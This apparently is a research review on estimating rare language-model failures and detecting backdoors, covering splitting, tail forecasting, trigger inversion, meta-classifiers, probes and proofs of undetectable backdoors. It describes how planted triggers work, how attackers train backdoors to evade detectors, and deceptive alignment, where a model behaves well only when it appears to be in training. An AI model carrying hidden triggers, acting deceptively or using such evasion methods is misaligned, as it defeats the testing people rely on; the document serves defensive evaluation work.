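Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs that are rare across inputs. They made the model always pick its most probable token and tested methods for estimating how often random inputs would lead it to a particular token. They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or Spanish words. For each combination of model and input type, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, then selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

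They compared four methods. Two of them apply importance sampling to inputs:

- Token reweighting makes each input token more likely if it tends to raise the score of the target, treating the positions separately.
- A guided random walk changes one input token at a time and favors changes that raise the target's score. It can find tokens that work only in combination.

The other two extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, so they don't need to find an input that produces the target:

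- Recombination splits the final activity for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. From 65,536 real inputs it creates about 4.3 billion artificial cases, some of which may produce the target even if no real input did.
- A bell curve models the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and its tail gives the estimate.

Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by recombination, and the bell curve barely beat a constant guess. The error measure was d − ln d − 1, where d is the true probability divided by the estimate. The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. Because the penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results using the known true probabilities, which an evaluator with a real model wouldn't have.

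In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the benchmark with a measure that can handle estimates of zero. For the rarest tokens, the two input searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. Recombination avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

Their own method, *adaptive splitting*, breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps:

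P(failure) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × …

The method starts with many points representing possible internal activity, sampled from a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs. It scores each point by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It discards the points below a threshold and replaces them with copies of the remaining points. It then moves the copies slightly, rejecting any move that would take them below the threshold. It raises the threshold and repeats these steps until the target is the top choice. If a tenth of the points are kept at each of nine levels, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹.

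Splitting was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token. The spread of errors ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude across the estimators. When over- and underestimates carried similar penalties, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. Recombination could do better when underestimates carried much larger penalties, because it tends to overestimate. The reference values are also rough for the rarest events, since an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

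A disadvantage of working with internal activity is that the points that reach the target may not correspond to any text a user could type. Parulekar and Liu also tested only small models and single tokens, and describe splitting as "not a formal safety-certification method".

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to actual prompts and need only the model's answers. They generate prompts from random numbers using a second model's vocabulary, then raise the threshold for how severe the answer must be. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. These probabilities apply to the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say they do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

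### Forecasting the worst query

Importance sampling and splitting both produce many failures on purpose. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that this may be dangerous even during a test when the failures are severe. Forecasting avoids this danger by measuring how close ordinary queries come to a failure and extrapolating to larger numbers of queries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the elicitation probabilities of a small set of queries to forecast the highest one in a much larger set. The method therefore addresses failures that are rare across inputs, using the probability that each input produces a failing output. These probabilities can also serve as the graded loss that CVaR needs.

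Each elicitation probability r becomes a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln r),

which rises as r does. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect that for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ then gives the expected score of the worst of n queries.

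On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln r by the same proportion. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the forecast exponent is 4.5 for 10,000 queries and about 3.4 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behavior about 0.04% of the time.

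Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and ran them on several of Anthropic's models from 2024. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on up to 90,000, or up to 500,000 for the chance of at least one failure. That chance depends on all the queries together:

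1 − Πᵢ (1 − r(xᵢ)).

The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the highest ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 100 queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
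| Share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, the line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal model's were too low 72% of the time. Individual forecasts from the line were usually close, with 72% falling within a factor of ten of the truth. But the line's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

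These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities. A harmful answer can take many other forms. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted how many contained a keyword specific to the substance. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. This test covered only substances whose highest elicitation probability among 100 queries was below 50%, since those are the cases where a developer would want a forecast.

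Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to get the elicitation probabilities. In a test with 7,725 paraphrased requests, estimates from 30% of the requests predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70% well. But the split was random, so paraphrases of the same request almost certainly fell on both sides.

### A trigger that gives no warning

All these methods need something that connects ordinary behavior to the failure.

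| Method | What is rare | What leads to the failure | Lowest rate checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | Outputs | Examples of harmful answers | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Outputs | A surrogate that rises before the event | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Input search (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs | Token changes that raise the target's score | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Adaptive splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Inputs | Activity that gets closer to the target | About 10⁻⁹ |
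| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Inputs | A tail that stays straight | About 10⁻⁵ |

A secret trigger can remove that connection. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers factual questions and normally ignores a user's wrong suggestion. If the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the suggestion. Nothing in its ordinary behavior reveals this phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

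Sampling more answers to questions without the phrase doesn't help. Importance sampling can precisely estimate how often the model agrees with wrong suggestions when the phrase is absent, but that rate may be no higher than in a clean model. If the evaluator already knows the phrase, a few ordinary samples are enough.

A search over inputs works only if part of the trigger has some effect. In the earlier example, the trigger is a secret phrase of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. If each correctly placed token raises the score a little, a search that settles one position at a time needs at most 500,000 tries. If nothing changes until all five are in place, the search is no better than guessing among all 10²⁵ combinations. The models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained fall between these extremes, because part of the trigger was often enough to set off the hidden behavior. An attacker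 can make partial triggers less effective by training the model on near misses, as Haselhorst and colleagues did with their test models.

Splitting has the same difficulty. Eshra and colleagues can raise their threshold gradually because answers come in all lengths. If every answer without the trigger gets a severity of zero, there is no intermediate level to reach. Parulekar and Liu use internal activity in their version, but they fit the starting distribution to ordinary inputs, and a trigger may produce activity unlike that distribution.

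Search has already failed in easier cases. The input searches returned zero for some rare tokens in models where nobody had planted anything, and the random walk over texts found nothing when the probability was below about 10⁻⁵. The true probabilities were all above zero, so an estimate of zero can mean that the search failed.

Wu and Hilton see this as a reason to develop methods that don't search for triggering inputs. Their example is a model that outputs a scrambled code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but estimating the code's probability is easy if one treats the output as random. Doing the same for a backdoor would require understanding the model's internal workings well enough to predict a trigger's effect without seeing the trigger.

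Wu and Hilton also suggest a test for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well only when it appears to be in training. The evaluator would choose a distribution of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might meet in deployment, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe. For a random five-token trigger, that chance could be as low as 10⁻²⁵, sixteen orders of magnitude below the lowest rate in the table. If "catastrophe" were loosely defined, a clean model might produce one by accident more often than that, so they say the definition would have to be strict enough to rule out accidents.

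A forecast can fail without any sign of trouble in the data. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a trigger that always works, and the evaluator tests 1,000 queries. There is a 98% chance that none of them contains the trigger. The highest scores may then lie on a straight line, and extrapolating it would give a worst elicitation probability of 0.04% in 100,000 queries, as in the earlier example. But a deployment of that size would contain about two queries with the trigger, each with an elicitation probability of 100%.

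In the closest experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum examined what happens when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. They divide the forecast error into random noise, which usually makes the forecast too high, and the effects of the tail's shape. The forecast can be far too low if scores rise faster than the fitted line or if the test set lacks a rare kind of risky input.

They then tried forecasting on real user prompts labeled "toxic", counting an answer as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They chose that example to illustrate a large error, but it required extrapolating to only about eight times as many prompts, drawn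 at random from the same collection. Nobody had planted a trigger in these models, so a straight tail is not a safe assumption even for ordinary failures.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model must not reveal a password, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. Both methods lowered the worst-case risk by about the same amount. But the training has to include the rare inputs, or others that affect the model in a similar way. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists has no reason to include its trigger in the training set.

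## Can inspecting the model find triggers that testing misses?

If defense E misses a twenty-first trigger that is a secret phrase, testing is very unlikely to find it. But the phrase must have left some trace in the weights, because the weights make the model respond to it. An evaluator who has a copy of the model can look for that trace without first guessing the phrase.

An evaluator can look for hidden triggers inside a model in four main ways. They can try to reconstruct the trigger, train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones, watch the model's internal activity for signs of a trigger, or compare the model with another that has learned its ordinary behavior. Only reconstruction gives the evaluator a candidate trigger to test on the model.

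### Reconstructing the trigger

*Trigger inversion* treats the trigger as an unknown and solves for it. The evaluator picks a behavior to worry about and searches for the string t that makes it most likely across ordinary inputs x:

minimize over t the average of −log p(target behavior | x with t added).

The search follows gradients, which show how small changes in the model's representation of each word would affect the result.

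On chat models, gradient search tends to find general jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Their defender has the weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has no clean copy of the model. Gradient search never recovered a planted trigger in this setting.

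A cruder method did better, partly because the test made the trigger easier to find. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts at the position used in training. The real trigger had the highest ASR in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and it was in the top three in 17. So a trigger often stands out once it is on the list, but a real defender would have to include it without knowing what it is. Testing single tokens already takes 3.6 million answers, and testing all pairs from the same list would take about 86 billion.

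A high rank is also weak evidence of a planted trigger if the model is easy to jailbreak. In one model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label. Hughes and colleagues therefore also measure how strongly the input is coupled to the weights behind the model's normal safe behavior. Planted triggers tend to bypass those weights and weaken the coupling, unlike most general jailbreaks. Filtering on this measurement removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

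Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid a blind search by getting the model to repeat its own poisoned training data:

1. They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole training examples this way, and they reproduce the poisoned ones more exactly than the clean ones.
2. They collect strings that recur across the outputs.
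3. They score pieces of these strings by three signs of a trigger. The model gives the candidate little weight when processing the rest of the prompt, becomes more certain of its next words, and departs from its usual answer.
4. They add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and check whether the behavior changes.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that repeat a fixed sentence and in 5 of 6 that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In one of the insecure-code models, the string it found did not resemble the true trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The misses happened because the trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten.

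These success rates depend on the kind of backdoor. The method is designed to find a fixed phrase that the model memorized during supervised fine-tuning. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence of memorization. The search doesn't require knowing the harmful behavior in advance, but the final check uses one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a different harm would need a new score. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, which could be as high as 21% by the zero-failure bound.

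*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that never runs the suspect model. It subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's to isolate what fine-tuning changed, then measures how strongly that change acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless on their own, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects much the same tokens. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tuned models. In tests on models with less than half a billion weights, the top-ranked token was part of the true trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger", so an evaluator would have a much smaller search for the full phrase.

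An attacker who knows the formula can train a model to evade it. The paper tested this on eight models, using two triggers and four penalty strengths. The method's top candidate was never a trigger token, yet the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual point in the network, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Nobody has measured how many false alarms such a list would produce.

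The trace the method detects is also separate from the backdoor's mechanism. Restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the attack success rate at 97%. In another model, the method still identified the trigger after further training had destroyed the backdoor. The trace is therefore not a reliable way to judge whether a repair has worked.

### Classifiers trained on known backdoors

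A *meta-classifier* classifies whole models. The defender trains a collection of clean and backdoored models, summarizes the weights in each layer with statistics such as the median and the maximum, and fits a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The defender doesn't have to guess the trigger, but the method works only if the backdoor in the suspect model has affected the weights in a similar way to the backdoors in the collection.

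Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested what happens when an attacker simply trains harder or more gently than usual. They compared a meta-classifier with two trigger-inversion methods, PICCOLO and DBS, on text classifiers with three kinds of backdoor:

- For moderate training, they poisoned 3% of the data and stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time.
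- For conservative training, they poisoned 0.5%, halved the learning rate and stopped at the same point.
- For aggressive training, they poisoned 3%, used five times the moderate learning rate and made 200 passes through the data.

The table gives the share of backdoored models that each detector caught.

| Model and detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, meta-classifier | 100% | 89% | 0% |
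| RoBERTa-Large, PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-Large, DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% |
| Electra-Base, meta-classifier | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Electra-Base, PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Electra-Base, DBS | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, meta-classifier | 77% | 17% | 7% |

Conservative training leaves a weaker backdoor. In a case that Yan and colleagues examined closely, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search could reach the trigger without flagging it. Aggressive training makes the model respond to the exact trigger but not to similar strings, so gradients can't guide the search toward the trigger. It also moves the weights well outside the range the meta-classifier was trained on.

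In the main experiments, on a smaller RoBERTa model, both changes made detection harder in only 12 of 18 settings. One exception was a trigger consisting of a single rare word, which DBS could reconstruct in hate-speech classifiers at any intensity. The aggressive backdoors that evaded detection on RoBERTa-Large and Electra-Base still worked 100% of the time, and the models' ordinary accuracy was within a percentage point of a clean model's.

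### The average detection rate has the same problem as the average ASR

On RoBERTa-Large, the meta-classifier catches an average of 63% of backdoors across the three intensities, compared with 52% for PICCOLO and 37% for DBS. At each detector's worst intensity, PICCOLO catches 37%, DBS 21% and the meta-classifier 0%. An attacker can therefore evade the meta-classifier completely at that intensity, even though it has the best average. Defense B similarly had a low mean ASR but one trigger that always worked.

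The average would be the right score for backdoors planted by attackers who didn't consider detection, if the test contained the same mix of backdoors. But an attacker who has read about meta-classifiers will choose aggressive training. All three detectors together would catch at least 57% of aggressively trained backdoors, the rate PICCOLO achieves alone, but each added detector also adds false alarms.

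The table doesn't show false alarms because it covers only backdoored models. On a standard benchmark, DBS caught 69% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. If one model in a thousand on a public repository had a backdoor, DBS would flag about 250 clean models for each backdoored one it caught. The meta-classifier also caught 69% and flagged none of the 70 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4%. At the same backdoor rate, that would mean about 60 false alarms for each backdoored model caught.

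### Watching for the trigger in use

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which probes detected, with an AUROC above 99%, that a model was about to misbehave. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random ordinary one. Some probes were trained only on generic pairs of contrasting statements, without any examples of the trigger.

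The same paper points out that detecting misbehavior as it happens is a different problem from finding the trigger. A probe has nothing to detect before release if the evaluator has no prompt containing the trigger, but it may catch the misbehavior when an attacker uses the trigger after release. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a model than for certifying it.

An internal signal that detects a trigger may not control the behavior that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. When the triggers were known in advance, these features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But some features that detected the trigger did not control the switch, while removing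 certain others suppressed it.

False alarms are the main practical difficulty with rare triggers. If one query in a million contains the trigger, a probe that catches 99% of triggered queries and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 10,000 false alarms for each real catch.

Srivastava shows how to correct for a probe's errors when estimating how often a trigger appears in use. The correction is the earlier formula for judging errors, solved for the true rate. If f is the share of inputs that the probe flags, then

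estimated trigger rate = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If a probe has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% and flags 3% of inputs, the trigger rate is about 2%. This method could work for a trigger like emotional distress on a companionship app. For a trigger that appears once in a million queries, the FPR would have to be known extremely precisely. If the true FPR were 1.1% instead of 1%, the estimate would be off by about 0.1 percentage points, which is a thousand times the trigger's actual rate. The TPR is also unknown for a trigger that nobody has seen.

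Srivastava also states how many samples are enough to estimate the total risk with a probe, but the proof contains an error, so this number is unproved. The proof estimates the average loss on triggered inputs using a correction that ignores how common those inputs are. If the probe correctly classifies 90% of triggered inputs and 90% of ordinary inputs, and 10% of all inputs contain the trigger, the corrected figure gives 56% of the weight to the loss on triggered inputs and 44% to the loss on ordinary inputs.

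### Comparing the suspect with a matched model

Haselhorst and colleagues trained their reference model to match a suspect's internal activity on everyday prompts. They then gave both models 518 groups of ten prompts, each sharing a topic or style, and ranked the groups by how much the two models' activity differed. They used the same groups for all twelve suspects, which had 7 to 9 billion weights.

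For eleven of the twelve models, at least one group related to the trigger ranked in the top ten. A random ranking would achieve that for only one or two. The exception was the DeepSeek model, which was tested for political censorship. For the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans, both "Harry Potter" and "expressing obsession with a fictional franchise" scored far above normal. Neither group contains the true trigger, but someone who saw both near the top could work out what to try next.

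This still falls short of recovering a trigger, because the output is a list of topics that a person must interpret, and it helps only if it includes something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues placed a few such groups of prompts in the pool by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. But an arbitrary secret string has no related topics. With the SPY Lab trojans, the differences were concentrated on harmful requests, which helps identify what the backdoor affects but not the string itself. When the researchers supplied the string, the two models' activity differed sharply, so here too detection is much easier once the trigger appears in the input.

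They also trained the Voldemort model as an attacker might, with a penalty for activity that differs from the original model's. With the strongest penalty, the "Harry Potter" group fell from 1st place to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't hide this way without sacrificing the backdoor. That holds for an attacker who needs the trigger to work reliably, but a backdoor with a low ASR can still be useful to a supplier who has a copy of the model. The experiment also covered only one backdoor.

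### Backdoors that provably escape inspection

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that in certain two-layer networks with a random first layer, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from an inspector who has all the weights. An honest trainer draws the first layer's weights from a bell curve, while the dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution with a secret pattern. Both then train the rest of the network in the normal way. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the network's output by slightly altering the input.

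No efficient algorithm can tell these backdoored networks from clean ones, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For one network design, the problem is *continuous learning with errors*, which means finding a hidden periodic pattern in noisy data. For the other, it is detecting a direction in the data that involves only a few of the variables. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that later work extended such results to pretrained image models. For one class of deep networks, even an inspector with unlimited computing power can't detect the backdoor.

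Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction works for any classifier but hides the backdoor only from people who can't see the weights. The trigger is an input with a valid digital signature, which the model can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Srivastava's secret-key trigger is similar, but it fails if the evaluator can compute the underlying function in the forward direction. With signatures, an evaluator who knows exactly how the check works still can't pass it. Someone who reads the weights might notice the checking mechanism and reject the model without learning a working trigger.

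*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when defense is possible. It describes a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on a trigger and on at most a share e of ordinary inputs. The defender receives the function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The defender has a chance only because the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger.

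If computing power is unlimited, the defender's best probability of being right is about

1 − constant × VC × e,

and never less than one half. VC is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination.

In this game, a rarer trigger is easier to defend against, even though it is harder to find through behavioral testing. The defender can learn a substitute function from random inputs, which almost never include the trigger, and check whether the substitute agrees with the original on the suspicious input. Activation matching relies on the same idea.

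The answer changes when the defense must run efficiently. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defense exists for that class. Under a cryptographic assumption, however, an attacker can scramble a program to hide its check for the trigger, so no efficient defense exists for general programs of manageable size. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, are easier to defend than to learn.

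### What the proofs imply for ordinary training

These impossibility results assume an attacker who constructs the weights or controls the random choices that go into them. A malicious supplier can do that, but someone who plants poisoned documents on the web has to rely on the developer's training to produce the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites an argument that this restricts the attacker severely, because poisoned data can only teach a trigger that training can learn, and an inspector with the weights can reconstruct any such trigger.

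The paper's success on all 14 ordinary backdoors fits that argument, but those models were tiny and nobody had tried to hide the backdoors. Larger models may be harder to inspect. The paper cites one weight-based detector whose AUROC (0.5 is chance) fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

The theorems rule out a general guarantee for models from an untrusted supplier, but they don't imply that an ordinarily trained language model contains an undetectable backdoor or that every inspection of such a model must fail. In the experiments so far, attackers have evaded inspection without cryptography. Training longer at a higher learning rate evaded the meta-classifier, and adding a penalty during training defeated the method that extracts triggers from weights.

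### Adding inspection to behavioral scores

A recovered trigger is the most valuable result because the evaluator can test it. Suppose a scanner finds the twenty-first trigger, which defense E misses. The evaluator could confirm that it works with a few prompts. E's mean ASR would then rise from 0% to 4.8%, and its highest ASR for any single trigger from 0% to 100%. The scanner's error rate would no longer matter, because the evidence would be the model's behavior.

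Inspection results are harder to use when they suggest a hidden behavior but don't identify its trigger. They can justify rejecting a model or testing some topics more heavily, but they don't give a success rate to put into the residual-risk formula.

The value of a clean scan depends on how often the scanner misses the kind of backdoor in question. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner missed 5 of 41 fixed-sentence backdoors. If its false-alarm rate is between 0% and 21%, a clean scan cuts the odds of such a backdoor by a factor of six to eight. No feasible number of random prompts could cut the odds that much for a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase. But the meta-classifier missed 93% of the aggressively trained backdoors in Yan and colleagues' Llama models, so a clean result from it would cut the odds of such a backdoor by at most 7%.

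## Which score fits which decision, and what evaluators report

Defense A leaves every trigger with a small chance of working, and defense B leaves one trigger that always works. Which is better depends on the decision, especially on who chooses the inputs, whether anyone can repair the damage from one failure, and how many tries an attacker gets.

| Decision | Who chooses the inputs | Is one failure recoverable? | Tries | Main evidence |
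|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking progress | The developer, in a test | Yes | Set by the test | Mean ASR on a fixed test |
| Choosing between two defenses | Users or attackers | Depends on the product | Set by the product's limits | Mean weighted by use, or the worst trigger within a budget |
| Releasing a model | Anyone | Sometimes, if the developer hosts the model; no, if it publishes the weights | Practically unlimited | Bounds for each kind of harm, and the worst family |
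| Accepting a model from an untrusted supplier | Whoever knows the trigger | Often not | One may be enough | Inspection, the model's origin and limits on its access |

### Tracking progress

A failure in a test harms nobody, and a developer comparing successive versions of a model wants to notice small improvements. The mean suits this comparison because it uses every trial, but when failures are rare, even the mean needs more trials than most tests have.

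Kaur calculated the *power* of eight widely used test suites, meaning the chance that each would detect a real fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had a power of 22.6%, so a developer who halved a 1% failure rate would usually see no significant change. Reaching 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts for each of the two models being compared. The suites do better when failures are more common, and half of them are large enough if the starting rate is 8%.

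These figures depend on assumed failure rates, and Kaur used only each suite's size. Two of the suites don't measure compliance with harmful requests. The XSTest prompts check whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur also works for APIsec, a security company that could gain from demand for more testing. But the arithmetic is easy to recompute, and the textbook formula for comparing two proportions also gives about 3,680 prompts.

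A test that is too small to detect an improvement can still rule out a high failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of producing no failures on 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. For a rate of 0.1%, reaching the same 5% limit takes 2,995 prompts, and none of the suites is that large.

Supporters of worst-family reporting rightly object that the mean can improve for years while one attack keeps working. Developers can easily address this by plotting the worst family's ASR next to the mean. A fixed test also gets easier as developers train on its prompts, so Kaur wants independent bodies to keep some test prompts private. People who doubt that behavioral tests can bound the risk have less reason to object to tracking the mean over time, as long as nobody later cites the trend as proof that a model is safe.

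### Choosing between two defenses

On the companionship app from earlier, users in distress set off the hidden behavior without meaning to. The company has conversation logs that show how often this happens, and it can often step in after a bad reply. It should choose the defense with the lower mean attack success rate, weighted by frequency and severity.

An assistant that can send payments is different, because an attacker chooses the input and a transfer may be impossible to reverse. The company can still limit the number of tries. Suppose it suspends an account after three failed attempts, and the attacker can't open another. An attacker with one trigger then has a 14% chance of success against A (1 − 0.95³). Against B, the limit makes no difference to an attacker who has trigger 20.

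Let h again be the probability that the attacker knows about trigger 20, and assume that an attacker who doesn't know keeps repeating one trigger picked at random. The chance of at least one success against B is h + (1 − h) × 5%, however many tries the attacker gets. Against A it is 1 − 0.95ᵏ for k tries. Setting the two equal gives the value of h below which B is safer:

| Tries allowed | Success against A | B is safer if h is below |
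|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% (never) |
| 3 | 14% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 59 | 95% | 95% |

A company that can estimate h and limit the number of tries can therefore compare the two probabilities directly, as supporters of expected harm recommend, without a special risk measure. The worst trigger is the better guide when nobody can say anything useful about h, or when attackers are likely to learn which triggers survive.

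Supporters of the average would object that judging by the worst trigger gives B no credit for blocking nineteen triggers. Someone who prefers CVaR would choose a tail share that reflects h, which would give B partial credit. Those who doubt behavioral testing would point out that the table covers only twenty known triggers, so a twenty-first could reverse the choice.

### Releasing a model

A developer deciding on a release can make two mistakes, releasing a dangerous model or delaying an acceptable one. Let K be the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of a needless delay. If P is the probability, after testing, that the model is dangerous, releasing it has the lower expected cost when

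P × K ≤ 1 − P,

or, in terms of odds, when P/(1 − P) ≤ 1/K. The odds after testing are the prior odds, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the test result. A clean result therefore justifies release only if its likelihood ratio is at most

1/(K × O).

With K = 100 and even prior odds, a clean test must cut the odds of danger a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts if the dangerous model fails on 1% of them and the acceptable one on 0.5%, 9,204 if both rates are a tenth as high, and 92,097 if they are a hundredth as high.

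The required number of prompts grows with the logarithm of K, so raising K from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the first figure, to 1,829. Making the failure a hundred times rarer multiplies that figure by about a hundred. People who disagree about how bad a wrong release would be may therefore still roughly agree on how large the test should be, but they are less likely to if they disagree about how rare the failure is.

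Prior odds can matter more than either score. If a developer puts the odds of danger (O) at 1 to 100 and K is 100, then K × O is already 1 and no test is needed. A confident developer could use the formula to justify skipping the evaluation, so readers need to see both K and O. Kaur includes both in a reporting template because together they set the threshold.

K also depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer can withdraw a hosted model or add a filter after the first incident, provided someone is watching for incidents, but nobody can recall published weights.

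Supporters of the average accept this rule in principle because it minimizes expected loss. They might want a separate loss for each kind of harm, and someone concerned with tail risk would insist on it, since a single K treats a mild failure and a catastrophe alike. A more serious objection, from computer security, is that clean results on random prompts are weak evidence about a model that attackers will try to break. The same threshold still works for attack campaigns if the evaluator knows how often a campaign succeeds against dangerous models and against acceptable ones. A release decision should therefore use both the bound from random prompts and the ASR of the worst family within a stated budget.

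If the test can't reach a trigger, no threshold helps. The likelihood ratio stays near 1 no matter how many prompts evaluators run, so other evidence has to justify the release.

### Accepting a model from an untrusted supplier

A malicious supplier knows the trigger, may need only one try, and can make sure the model passes any published test. Against such a supplier, an attack success rate is useful only for triggers that the buyer already knows or recovers.

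The cost threshold still shows how much evidence the buyer needs. Suppose one model in a thousand on a public repository has a backdoor, and installing one would cost 10,000 times as much as rejecting a clean model. K × O is then about 10, so the buyer needs evidence that cuts the odds of a backdoor tenfold. A clean result on random prompts barely changes the odds if the trigger is a secret phrase. A clean result from Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner would cut the odds of a fixed-sentence backdoor by a factor of six to eight, which is not quite enough.

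The buyer can also reduce K. If keeping the model away from payment systems halved the possible damage, K × O would fall to about 5, and the clean scan would be enough for that kind of backdoor. For other kinds, the buyer may not know how often the scanner misses them, in which case limiting the model's access is more dependable than running another scan.

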